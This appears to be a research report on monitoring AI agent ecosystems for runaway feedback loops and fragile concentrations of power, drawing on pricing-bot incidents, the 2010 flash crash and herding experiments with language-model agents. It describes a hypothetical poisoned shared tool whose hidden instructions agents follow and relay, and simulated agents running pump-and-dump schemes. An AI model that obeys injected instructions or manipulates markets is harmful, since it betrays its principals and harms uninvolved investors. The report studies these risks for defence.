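# Monitoring an ecosystem of AI agents for harmful feedback loops and fragile concentrations of power

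## What is an agent ecosystem, and why watch it as a whole?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. An agent ecosystem is a large number of such agents with different owners, together with the people, tools, markets and registries through which they interact. Developers mostly check agents one at a time. Monitoring an ecosystem means collecting data on the whole population while it is in use and looking for signs of harm that no single agent's record would show. Most of the systems needed to do this do not yet exist at the scale of the open internet. Researchers have measured a few parts of the ecosystem and simulated others, but much of the remaining work is still at the proposal stage.

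### Agents and the protocols that connect them

Unlike a chatbot that answers once, an agent works in repeated steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the federal government, describes an agent's parts. The model does the planning. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in, sometimes pausing for a person's approval. Further software, the scaffold, gives the model its tools and memory. Many copies of one design can run at once, each with its own context, so the size of an ecosystem can change within minutes. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

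Agents increasingly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 and describes as an open standard for connecting AI applications to external systems (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*). The owner of a database or a design program sets up an MCP server that lists the available operations, and any agent with MCP software can then call them without custom code for that pairing. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. Downloads overstate use because automated software builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Tool calls are a better measure, and they have grown too. Calls by ChatGPT users reached 98 times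 their January level by August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, classifies a growing majority of them as "action" tools.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, links agents to each other, whereas MCP links an agent to a tool. An operator publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what its agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, hands over a task and receives the result without needing a human to broker the exchange. The first stable version, from March 2026, added signed cards, so that a reader can check cryptographically who issued one. The Agentic AI Foundation reports more than 150 supporting organisations in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). One production use it lists is Huawei's phone assistant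 Celia, which passes long-running tasks to agents inside other companies' apps.

### What agents were doing in 2026

Links between agents of different owners were rarer than these growth figures suggest. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they mostly found two kinds of deployment. Staff used agents internally for work that a person or a program could check, such as code. Customers dealt with narrow agents with strict guardrails, which processed documents or answered queries from a handbook. Even when several agents worked on a case, one typically passed the whole file to the next and did no further work on it. They found no organisation that had deliberately connected agents across its business functions. This seems at odds with the foundation's list of production uses. The foundation has a protocol to promote, and the consultation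 covered only a selection of firms, so it is still unclear how common such links are.

Agent payments were also small. In *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, Hobart-Williams (2026) reported that Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October, and that its chief executive expected agent commerce to stay "very small" compared with the rest of its business over the following year. Hobart-Williams also reported an estimate, cited by Mastercard in July, that agents mediate 0.4% of online retail transactions worldwide by number and 0.2% by value.

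The best-measured part of the ecosystem is x402, a protocol that software uses to pay for things on the web. When an agent requests something that costs money, such as one call to a data service, the server responds with its payment terms and the web status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs a transfer of a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator then posts the transfer to a blockchain and pays the network fee. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million such payments on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

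Promoters had taken such counts as proof that an agent economy had arrived. Ling and colleagues traced the payments and found that in 21% of them, the money returned to the same wallet or circulated within a closed group of wallets. In another 64%, payer and payee belonged to the same cluster of wallets, linked by a common funder or a telltale pattern in their addresses. Some of those clusters may be honest platforms moving money among their own users' agents, but their payments are not evidence of independent buyers. Because the facilitator covers the fee, an operator can pay itself millions of times for almost nothing. A monitor that only counted transactions would have greatly overestimated the size of this economy.

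### How sound agents can do harm together

If agents still interact so little, the case for watching them all must rest on how harm arises once they do. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, tells a fictional story that begins with an outage at a cloud provider. Agents at many internet companies respond by starting servers at rival providers. The rivals' agents classify the surge of requests as a possible cyberattack, lock out new customers and slow down existing ones. Companies with their own servers switch to them, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts.

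Each of these agents would pass a test on its own. The failover agent finds new capacity when its provider goes offline, the security agent throttles a sudden flood of traffic, and the utility's agent sheds load before the grid fails. Such a test fixes a situation *x* and checks the agent's action *a = f(x)*. In use, the next situation depends on what all *n* agents have just done, *x′ = g(a₁, …, aₙ)*. The blackout comes from *g*, and a tester learns little about *g* by studying *f* alone, however thoroughly.

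Several papers give reasons to watch the ecosystem as a whole. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) observe in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that well-behaved components do not always produce a well-behaved system, so one has to assess effects at the system level. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers test in isolation systems that will soon interact, and that errors tolerable in one agent can compound across a network. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) add in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that releasing AI systems changes the environment, which then drifts away from the data developers used to train and test those systems.

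Developers should test agents in groups, which can expose mechanisms that nobody had thought of. But these tests cannot certify a whole population. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, plus all the larger groups, and no tester has access to the agents of a thousand different owners, who may swap the underlying model the following week.

Monitoring therefore does a different job from testing before release. A monitor here is whoever or whatever collects data on the ecosystem as a whole and looks for signs of harm. In the cloud story, it might have detected failover requests climbing at several providers at once. Stopping the blackouts would have taken an intervention as well, such as a cap on how fast agents may rent new servers. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, keeps these jobs in separate layers. Each agent must meet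 a baseline of safety before it enters a market. The market's own rules include circuit breakers, which automatically slow or halt activity when some measure crosses a threshold. A monitoring layer sits above both and analyses the data the market produces.

### Two things to watch for

This report covers monitoring for harmful feedback loops and fragile concentrations of power. Neither phrase has a standard definition for agents, so the definitions below are working ones. Darius and colleagues also call their basic terms working definitions, "neither universal nor exhaustive". Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to track the concentration of power. They suggest starting from older methods for finding powerful people in social networks, which would need to be extended to cover each agent's tools and resources.

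In a feedback loop, agents' actions change what agents later observe, and so what they do next. Many loops are harmless or useful. For example, when a price rises, buyers hold back and the price settles. A loop becomes harmful when activity keeps setting off more activity and this harms people. The activity grows if the loop gain, the average amount of further activity that one unit of activity sets off, is above 1, and shrinks if it is below 1. The cloud story is a cascade, in which one agent's choice leads others to follow. It would have become a loop if the blackouts had knocked out more data centres and so set off more failover agents.

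Concentration is the degree to which a few agents, owners or suppliers hold most of some quantity, such as payments, computing power or traffic. Economists measure it with indices. A concentration is fragile if its failure, capture (someone taking control of it for their own ends) or sudden loss would harm many others that depend on it. Size is not a reliable guide to fragility. A registry where most agents look one another up might earn nothing, yet its failure could harm many of them. Registries are part of the ecosystem's shared infrastructure, along with the marketplaces, tools, identity services and reputation systems that many agents use.

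Harmful feedback loops and fragile concentrations of power also reinforce each other. If most agents in a market run on the same model, they are likely to react to news in the same way, so a disturbance that would have died out among agents running on different models can grow.

### Where the idea came from

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, gave an early account of AI harm with no single culprit. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to happen no matter which agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and that person catches up. The leader may change several times. It can be easier to keep one person from reaching the restaurant by redirecting the whole group than by redirecting that person alone.

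The darker example is the "Production Web", in which companies automate their management because competitors do, trade ever faster with one another, and end up as a self-contained economy that uses up resources people need to live. Critch tells the story several times, changing who automates what and when, but the ending stays the same because competitive pressure drives every version. Oversight also fails in different ways. In one version, the companies abandon human-run currencies and auditors lose their paper trail. In another, governments demand regular reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules until the strict countries give way. The stories don't estimate how likely this outcome is. They are useful for monitoring because they draw attention to the pressure that keeps a process going, which may persist after somebody has fixed or shut down any particular agent.

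Monitoring agents requires knowing where they operate and what they do. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn this. A year later, Hammond and colleagues looked beyond agents to the networks they form. They sort failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and trace them to conditions that include network effects and destabilising dynamics, in which systems that adapt to one another can fall into dangerous feedback loops. They list monitoring as a research direction for both conditions, but acknowledge that groups of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025 and that most existing ones were tightly controlled.

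Tomašev and colleagues gave a stronger reason to watch the whole ecosystem in December 2025, when they proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis. It holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, may first appear in a network of narrower agents. Most safety work assumes instead that AGI would arrive as one model from one developer, who could test it before release. In their illustration, one agent coordinates a financial report, another searches for news and filings, another extracts the figures and another runs the analysis, so the group has an ability none of its members has. They argue that economics also favors such networks, because a top model costs too much for most jobs and cheaper specialists fill the gap. MCP and A2A support these networks by letting agents find and borrow one another's skills.

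The moment of arrival might go unnoticed, so Tomašev and colleagues would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also map agents as points, linked by their messages, payments or delegations, and watch this interaction graph for a stable, busy cluster that starts to act as a core.

The hypothesis relies on single agents having patchy abilities, and that premise has weakened. Part of the evidence was that most models could not handle software tasks longer than about three hours, and the best single agents can now handle much longer ones. The argument from cost holds up better. The case for monitoring does not depend on the hypothesis, since a blackout like the one in Schneier's essay does not require general intelligence.

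### Three settings for governance

How much a monitor can see depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as when an insurer automates its own claims process. It sets the permissions, can log every message and can switch any agent off. Monitoring still takes work because agents act faster than people can read, their messages to one another can gradually become impossible for people to follow, and a bad outcome may not result from any single faulty step. But the organisation has all the data and the authority to act on it.

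In federated governance, agents from several organisations interact under agreed rules, for instance on a shared marketplace. Each organisation governs its own agents but cannot inspect how the others' agents work. Monitoring therefore depends on what the members have agreed to record and share. Members also have different incentives, and a firm whose agents profit from a harmful feedback loop has little reason to be the first to report it. The marketplace operator may see every trade there but nothing the same agents do elsewhere.

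In open environments, agents interact with unknown parties over public infrastructure, and nobody governs the whole. Reid and colleagues treat distrust as the sensible default, so every interaction should be contained and verified, though participants can voluntarily adopt common standards. Failures appear across the population of agents, where identities are short-lived and no organisation is obliged to keep records for anyone else. A single coding agent could pass through all three settings in an afternoon by working on its owner's files, handing a task to a partner's agent, and then buying data from an unknown server.

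Much of the data that someone monitoring the open setting would want is missing. The x402 payments are close to a best case, because every one is recorded on a public ledger. Even so, Ling and colleagues could only narrow the independent spending on Base to a hundredfold range. The lower bound, $187,861, is the amount that demonstrably reached a service they could name, and the upper bound, $20.3 million, is the amount they could not prove was manufactured.

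## How does a feedback loop between agents become harmful?

Whether a feedback loop dampens or amplifies a disturbance depends on the direction and size of the agents' response. For example, if a cloud provider's servers fill up and agents send work elsewhere, the load falls again. If the agents instead reserve spare servers before those run out, the shortage gets worse and prompts more reservations.

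### Loop gain

The loop gain *g* (a number, unlike the earlier function *g* that described the environment) is the average number of further actions that one action causes. At a gain of 0.5, one action leads to an average of half a further action, which leads to a quarter, and so on. The average total *T* is the first action plus *g* copies of the same process, so *T* = 1 + *gT*, which gives *T* = 1/(1 − *g*). The total is 2 actions at a gain of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. An increase from 0.9 to 0.99 would be hard to notice in any single agent, but it makes the average chain ten times as long.

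When the gain is above 1, the sum has no limit. At a gain of 1.1, the fiftieth round contains about 117 actions for each one at the start, and growth continues until money or capacity runs out or a rule stops it.

These are averages, and individual chains vary a lot. Suppose the number of further actions each action sets off follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. Then even at a gain of 1.1, about 82% of chains started by a single action die out by chance. A history without runaway chains is therefore weak evidence that the gain is below 1.

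In a dampening loop, the response opposes the disturbance, so the gain is negative. With a gain of −0.5, the same formula gives 1/1.5, so two thirds of the original disturbance remains.

### The $23 million textbook

In April 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon provided an unusually clear example of a feedback loop. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, for more than a million dollars. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and a few hours later bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's. The biologist Michael Eisen recorded the prices in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database reprints.

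The gain of a loop is the product of the responses around it, here 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684. Every round raised both prices by about 27%, so they doubled roughly every three days. Starting from the first price Eisen saw and applying only the two rules reproduces the later ones almost exactly:

| Seller | Price from the two rules | What Eisen recorded |
|---|---|---|
| profnath | (starting point) | $1,730,045.91 |
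| bordeebook | $2,198,177 | about $400,000 above profnath |
| profnath | $2,194,440 | no figure |
| bordeebook | $2,788,232 | nearly $2.8 million |
| profnath | $2,783,492 | within $5,000 of bordeebook |
| bordeebook | $3,536,674 | $3,536,675.57 |

Ten rounds after the first bordeebook price in the table, the same rules give the peak price of about $23.7 million, reached on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's fell to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much.

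Each rule had a plausible purpose. Undercutting by a fraction of a percent makes a copy the cheapest new one. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Bordeebook had far more customer ratings, which might persuade some buyers to pay extra. A review of either rule alone would not have revealed the runaway prices. With profnath's rule unchanged, any markup above about 0.17%, far below bordeebook's 27%, would have pushed the product of the two multipliers past 1. Neither seller had a sanity check on the final price.

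### What raises the gain or destabilises a loop

Even slight similarity between agents can greatly increase the imbalance in their combined actions. Suppose 10,000 agents each buy or sell one unit, with even odds. If they decide independently, most of their orders cancel out, and the typical imbalance is about 100 units (the square root of 10,000). If they all react the same way to one signal, the imbalance is 10,000 units. A correlation of just 0.01 between any two agents is enough to raise the typical imbalance to about 1,000 units. A correlation that small would be hard to detect by comparing two agents, but agents built on the same model could easily exceed it.

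Reid and colleagues describe how a harmful feedback loop could arise in a market such as insurance or retail energy, where a few sellers offer much the same service and agents shop on behalf of customers. One seller cuts its price, and the buyer agents all switch to it at once. The seller then raises its price in response to the demand, so the agents move to whichever seller is now cheapest, which raises its price too, and the cycle continues. This can be a problem even without runaway prices, because a seller can hardly plan when its whole customer base may arrive or leave overnight. The case is hypothetical, and experiments are needed to test whether groups of language-model agents really herd like this.

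**Delay** can make agents overshoot even when they follow a rule that works on fresh information. Say a provider has 100 jobs too many, and every minute agents move away 80% of the excess they see. With current figures, the excess falls to 20 and then to 4. With figures one minute old, the load swings back and forth, but the swings die out. With figures two minutes old, the agents keep moving jobs long after the excess has gone, so the swings grow. The provider ends up 156 jobs short, and then the agents send work back for too long, so the next peak is 215 jobs too many.

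Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, to slow the loop and give sellers, regulators and other agents time to respond. The delays work if somebody uses the time, or if the rule limits how many agents can move at once. In the example above, moving only 20% of the excess per minute would make the swings die out even with the two-minute lag. But a fixed wait for everyone could make the problem worse, because the same crowd would arrive together, acting on older prices.

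Faster agents fit more rounds of a feedback loop into the time a person needs to notice it, even though the gain per round stays the same. The textbook bots would have taken about seven weeks to raise the price from $135 to its peak at one round a day, but only 51 seconds at one round a second. Reid and colleagues note that bank runs and flash crashes are familiar, but that the prospect of such fast loops outside high-frequency trading is new.

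**Dense links** raise the gain. If each action reaches *k* other agents and each of them responds with probability *p*, the gain is *k* × *p*. When *p* is 2%, an action has a gain of 0.2 if it reaches 10 agents and 1.2 if it reaches 60. A public price or a shared tool registry can create that many links between agents that never exchange a message. Links can also help, for instance by giving an agent more places to send excess work, so the number of links alone doesn't determine whether a network is stable.

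### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented harmful loop between automated traders lasted little more than half an hour on 6 May 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* recounts how the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then rebounded. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, wrote the official findings, which came out on 30 September 2010 and are listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

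*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes a narrative of the crash that begins at 2:32 p.m. in New York. A mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers.

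Kyle explains in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the high-frequency trading firms at first slowed the fall in prices by buying, but soon worsened it by selling what they had bought. They also passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which drove up the trading volume. Because the fund's program followed volume, it sold faster.

As a rough calculation, if each contract the program sold was resold *k* times within the minute, it added 1 + *k* to the volume, and the program responded by selling 0.09 × (1 + *k*) more. This gain passes 1 when *k* is just over ten. The calculation illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of what happened, but volume per minute did run at nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

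By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

The fall had already spread to shares, because traders who exploit price gaps between markets had bought the falling futures and sold the matching shares. Many small investors had also placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, and there were few buyers for these. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier levels. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) that there was "no one culprit".

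Whether the fast traders caused the crash is still disputed. In the 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. In normal trading, they argue, the firms take the last few contracts at the best price just before it moves, which speeds up the move slightly. In a one-sided market, the same practice deepens the fall. Faster price moves then use up the remaining orders sooner, and the firms act even faster.

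The final version of *The Flash Crash*, which a finance journal accepted in 2016, is more cautious. It reports that the relation between the firms' trading and prices did not change significantly as prices fell, compared with the three days before, and it draws no causal conclusion. The firms never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, while long-term investors were trying to sell some 30,000 more than other long-term investors wanted to buy. That is good evidence that the firms did not start the crash, but it doesn't rule out that they amplified it. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts, which is small compared with the fund's order but nearly twice the buy orders left at the bottom. Traders who follow the same rule as on a calm day can still do harm when the market has changed.

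Other researchers emphasise different parts of this sequence. According to Kirilenko and colleagues' review, Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the prices of the futures and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs of abnormal order flow hours earlier. The data company Nanex argued that the selling fund's program never sold at whatever price buyers were offering, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders did. The official report does not independently confirm Kirilenko and colleagues' account, because its narrative drew partly on their early analysis.

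### When amplification is useful

Good tools also spread through amplifying loops. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, came out in January 2026 and quickly became the fastest-growing project on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Reid and colleagues. Users who publish extensions for a tool and recommend it bring in more users, so adoption accelerates until most of those who want the tool have it. If the gain were kept below 1, useful inventions would spread only as far as their makers could promote them.

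An attack can spread by the same route. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, an attacker alters a tool on a popular shared server. The tool still returns the data that agents expect, but with hidden instructions added. Some agents follow the instructions and others pass them along in summaries. Within hours, agents are following them at dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another. On a chart of adoption, this could look the same as the spread of a good tool.

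### What makes a loop pathological

A loop is pathological if it leads agents away from what they would choose independently, does not correct itself, and harms people inside or outside it. A loop can grow without meeting any of these conditions.

Applying the first condition means asking what each agent would do on its own information about the world, without reacting to the others' reactions. If thousands of agents install a fix for a serious flaw in a common program within an hour, they act in unison, but each would have done the same alone. The textbook bots, by contrast, asked for millions while fifteen used copies were on sale on the same page from $35.54, which no seller looking at those copies would have done. Such a direct comparison is rare, and for the flash crash the evidence is indirect. Prices returned nearly to their earlier level within about half an hour, which suggests that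 most of the fall did not reflect news about what the companies were worth.

A loop that doesn't correct itself can reach a ceiling and stay there, or go round in circles like the buyer agents, rather than grow forever. A dampening loop can also hold a market in a bad state. If sellers' pricing agents match every price cut, cutting prices wins nobody any customers, and prices settle well above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms in places with only two or three competitors. A monitor that looked only for rapid growth would miss this, and could just as easily miss loops that steadily build up one agent's wealth or reputation.

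The textbook spiral meets the first two conditions but hardly the third, since nobody is known to have paid the resulting price. The same two rules could do serious harm if applied to a scarce medicine. Sometimes a loop harms the agents in it. For example, agents that share a daily allowance of paid software calls may use it faster as it runs low, until all their tasks stall, including those of the agents that used little.

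The flash crash is a harder case. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in 2014 that such events probably do little to impair how markets allocate resources and risk. Prices did recover, but they needed a trading pause to do so, and the recovery came too late for people whose orders had already gone through at extreme prices. Many of them were ordinary investors who had no part in the futures trading where the loop began.

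## Do groups of language-model agents run away in experiments?

Groups of language-model agents often herd in experiments, and a few early choices can determine what hundreds of later agents pick. The strength of this herding varies a lot between models and depends on details such as whether a list puts popular items first. The main evidence comes from five simulation studies published between March and November 2026.

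### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

The largest of these experiments copies an earlier one on people. In 2006, the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts published the results of Music Lab, a website where visitors could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. In each of two experiments, they divided visitors among nine "worlds". In eight of them, visitors could see how many times each song had been downloaded in their own world. In the ninth, they saw no counts. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. Downloads were spread less evenly among the songs in the worlds with visible counts, and the most popular songs differed from world to world.

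Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated this with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs so that none could have appeared in the models' training data. Each agent received a persona (an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres) and a list of the 48 titles. It picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's recommendation count by one before the next agent's turn.

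Each model populated 17 worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. Each of the eight worlds with weak influence had 720 agents, who saw the counts next to titles in random order. The eight worlds with strong influence also had 720 agents each, who saw the counts in a list with the most recommended songs first. There were 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. The agents were very simple. Each one answered two prompts, used no tools and exchanged no messages with other agents.

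### Measuring herding

Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures. The first is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the choices in an influence world with those of agents who chose alone. If *p(i)* is song *i*'s share of all recommendations in the influence world and *q(i)* its share in the independent world, the divergence is

*D* = Σ *p(i)* log [*p(i)* / *q(i)*],

where the sum runs over all 48 songs. It is zero when the shares match, and it grows as recommendations pile up on songs that were less popular among independent agents. (The researchers added half a recommendation to every count so that no share was zero.) The average under strong influence was 1.19. For a sense of scale, suppose 48 songs are equally popular, and then all the recommendations move to just 15 of them. With natural logarithms, this gives a divergence of log(48/15), or about 1.16.

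Divergence can be high even if chance played no part, because agents in every world might have favoured the same songs. **Unpredictability** measures how much the results differ between parallel worlds. It is the absolute difference between a song's shares in two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. The average was 0.0239 under strong influence, compared with 0.0028 between random halves of the independent world. These numbers are small because each song has a small share. Multiplying them by 24, half the number of songs, gives the proportion of recommendations that would have to go to different songs to make two worlds match, which is about 57% under strong influence and 7% without influence.

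### What the agents recommended

All 13 models diverged from their independent choices under both kinds of influence. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as people had in Music Lab under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. The gap may be narrower under strong influence because people tend to pick from the top of any list. Most of the models picked almost evenly from all 48 positions when the order was random.

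Recommendations also became more unequal. The mean Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when recommendations are spread evenly across songs towards 1 when they all go to one song, rose from 0.446 in the independent worlds to 0.706 under weak influence and 0.794 under strong influence. These averages combine reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, with other models, and the two groups differed greatly. Each cell in the table gives the figure for weak influence, then for strong influence.

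| Population | Rise in Gini over independent choice | Correlation with independent choice | Correlation of first 30 with later choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.153 / 0.311 | 0.740 / 0.557 | 0.316 / 0.723 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.129 / 0.194 | 0.738 / 0.689 | 0.878 / 0.882 |
| Eight other models | 0.342 / 0.443 | 0.487 / 0.336 | 0.866 / 0.932 |

The last column shows how well the first 30 agents' choices predict those of everyone after them. The extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Under strong influence, whatever its first few agents happened to like became the hit. The first 30 agents' choices had a correlation of 0.998 with the later shares, while the choices of independent agents had a correlation of only 0.118 with those shares.

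People's cascades tended to correct themselves. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history in half and checked whether the second half was closer than the first to the independent ranking. In Music Lab it was closer in 15 of 16 worlds. The rank correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Among the language models, some worlds moved closer and others moved away, and the average change under strong influence was near zero. The researchers use "runaway cascade" to mean a lasting departure that depends on early history and doesn't reliably correct itself. Unlike the runaway book prices on Amazon, which grew every round, shares of recommendations can't grow without limit, and the differences between worlds mostly levelled off or shrank over time. A longer run might have shown some correction.

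The comparison with people is only rough. Music Lab's visitors heard the songs, decided how many to try and downloaded what they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics without audio and had to pick exactly four songs. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 songs to read instead of four, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Each population also ran on a single model, so the experiment didn't test populations that mix models.

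Divergence isn't necessarily an error either. An agent that has seen only titles has little information about the songs, so it may be sensible for it to consult the opinions of agents that have read the lyrics. But those agents also chose which lyrics to read by consulting other agents' opinions.

### Common favourites and arbitrary head starts

Agents running on a newer model herded much less in a task where every agent could look at all the options. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) gave 1,000 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each agent chose which to read in full, with no limit on the number. The agents were split into ten communities of 100, and in five of them each agent saw how many earlier members had chosen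 each paper.

Agents that saw the counts chose fewer papers, 14.3 on average against 17.3. Their five communities together covered 73 of the papers, compared with 90 for the independent communities, and the mean Gini coefficient rose from 0.753 to 0.844. But the overall ranking of papers barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.953 between the two conditions. About 11% of selections would have had to go to different papers for two communities to match, up from 7% without counts. The equivalent figure for the songs was 57%. It is hard to know how much of the difference between the songs and the papers is due to the newer model, because its agents also had full abstracts, no limit on their choices and no personas to make their tastes differ.

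Chupilkin then tested the effect of arbitrary early counts. In 20 new communities of ten agents, randomly chosen papers of middling appeal started with five selections that no agent had made. Agents chose a paper 60% of the time if it had this head start and 14.45% of the time if it didn't. The effect was just as strong among the last five agents as among the first five.

The same model looks fairly robust in one experiment and very easy to steer in the other. This is probably because copies of one model have much the same favourites, so the first few choices mostly match what later agents would have picked anyway. The extent to which agents rely on the counts would therefore show only when somebody tampers with the counts. If a marketplace ranked services by number of payments, an operator could cheaply give itself an early lead by paying itself repeatedly, as many x402 wallets appear to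 do.

### From one agent's response to a cascade

If agents react to one another in a regular way, it might be possible to predict a group's behaviour by testing one agent. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried this with 1,000 simulated social media users, all running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. They instructed each agent to maximise engagement, showed it a political post, and told it that *m* of the *k* accounts it followed supported the post. The agent decided whether to share the post, and decided again whenever more of its contacts shared it.

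First they measured *f(m, k)*, the probability that an agent says yes to a single prompt, by asking 200 times for each post and each pair of numbers. An agent that has declined may still say yes later, so the chance that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have is

*F(m, k)* = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)].

Repeated exposure can make a weak influence much stronger. For instance, if an agent has a 10% chance of sharing at each of five prompts, it ends up sharing 41% of the time.

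The agents had no fixed threshold for sharing a post, whether measured as a number of contacts who had shared it or as a fraction. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the same fraction, an agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Content mattered most for agents with few contacts. If one of three contacts had shared a post in favour of gun rights, an agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the three other posts, on migration and the police. In a sparse network averaging two contacts per agent, the gun-rights post could jump from about 1.6% of agents to 73%, while the other posts spread gradually as the number of initial sharers increased.

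A standard theory of cascades, using the measured responses, predicted the full simulations well, including how many initial sharers a post needed to take off. A simpler prediction, which averaged the response over all numbers of contacts, failed badly on a network with a few highly connected hubs. It predicted that posts would spread through the whole network from almost no initial sharers, when they actually needed 4% to 13% of agents. It failed because it gave each number of contacts equal weight, so agents with ten or more contacts accounted for 94% of the average despite being only 11% of the population.

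This result qualifies the point that tests of single agents reveal little about the system. Such tests were enough here because Baumann and Starnini had built the rest of the system. They knew every link, and their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the prediction had to work if the measurements were good. The prediction still took about two million prompts per post, and it covers one model with one set of instructions. Deployed agents also respond to their memories and to who is speaking, and nobody knows all the links between agents on the open internet.

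### A few harmful agents in a large market

The number of agents that a message could reach also mattered in a simulated financial market. In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) had between 100 and 2,000 agents trade and exchange messages for 30 simulated days. A minority ran a "pump and dump", talking up an asset and then selling it. The researchers counted a run as a collapse if harmful messages spread widely while prices were badly distorted or trading was drying up.

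Collapse was rare when few agents were harmful, but became common over a narrow range as their share increased. The share at which half of the runs collapsed fell from 4.7% (about 5 agents) in a society of 100 to 2.2% (44 agents) in a society of 2,000. A percentage that is safe in a small test may therefore be unsafe in a larger population.

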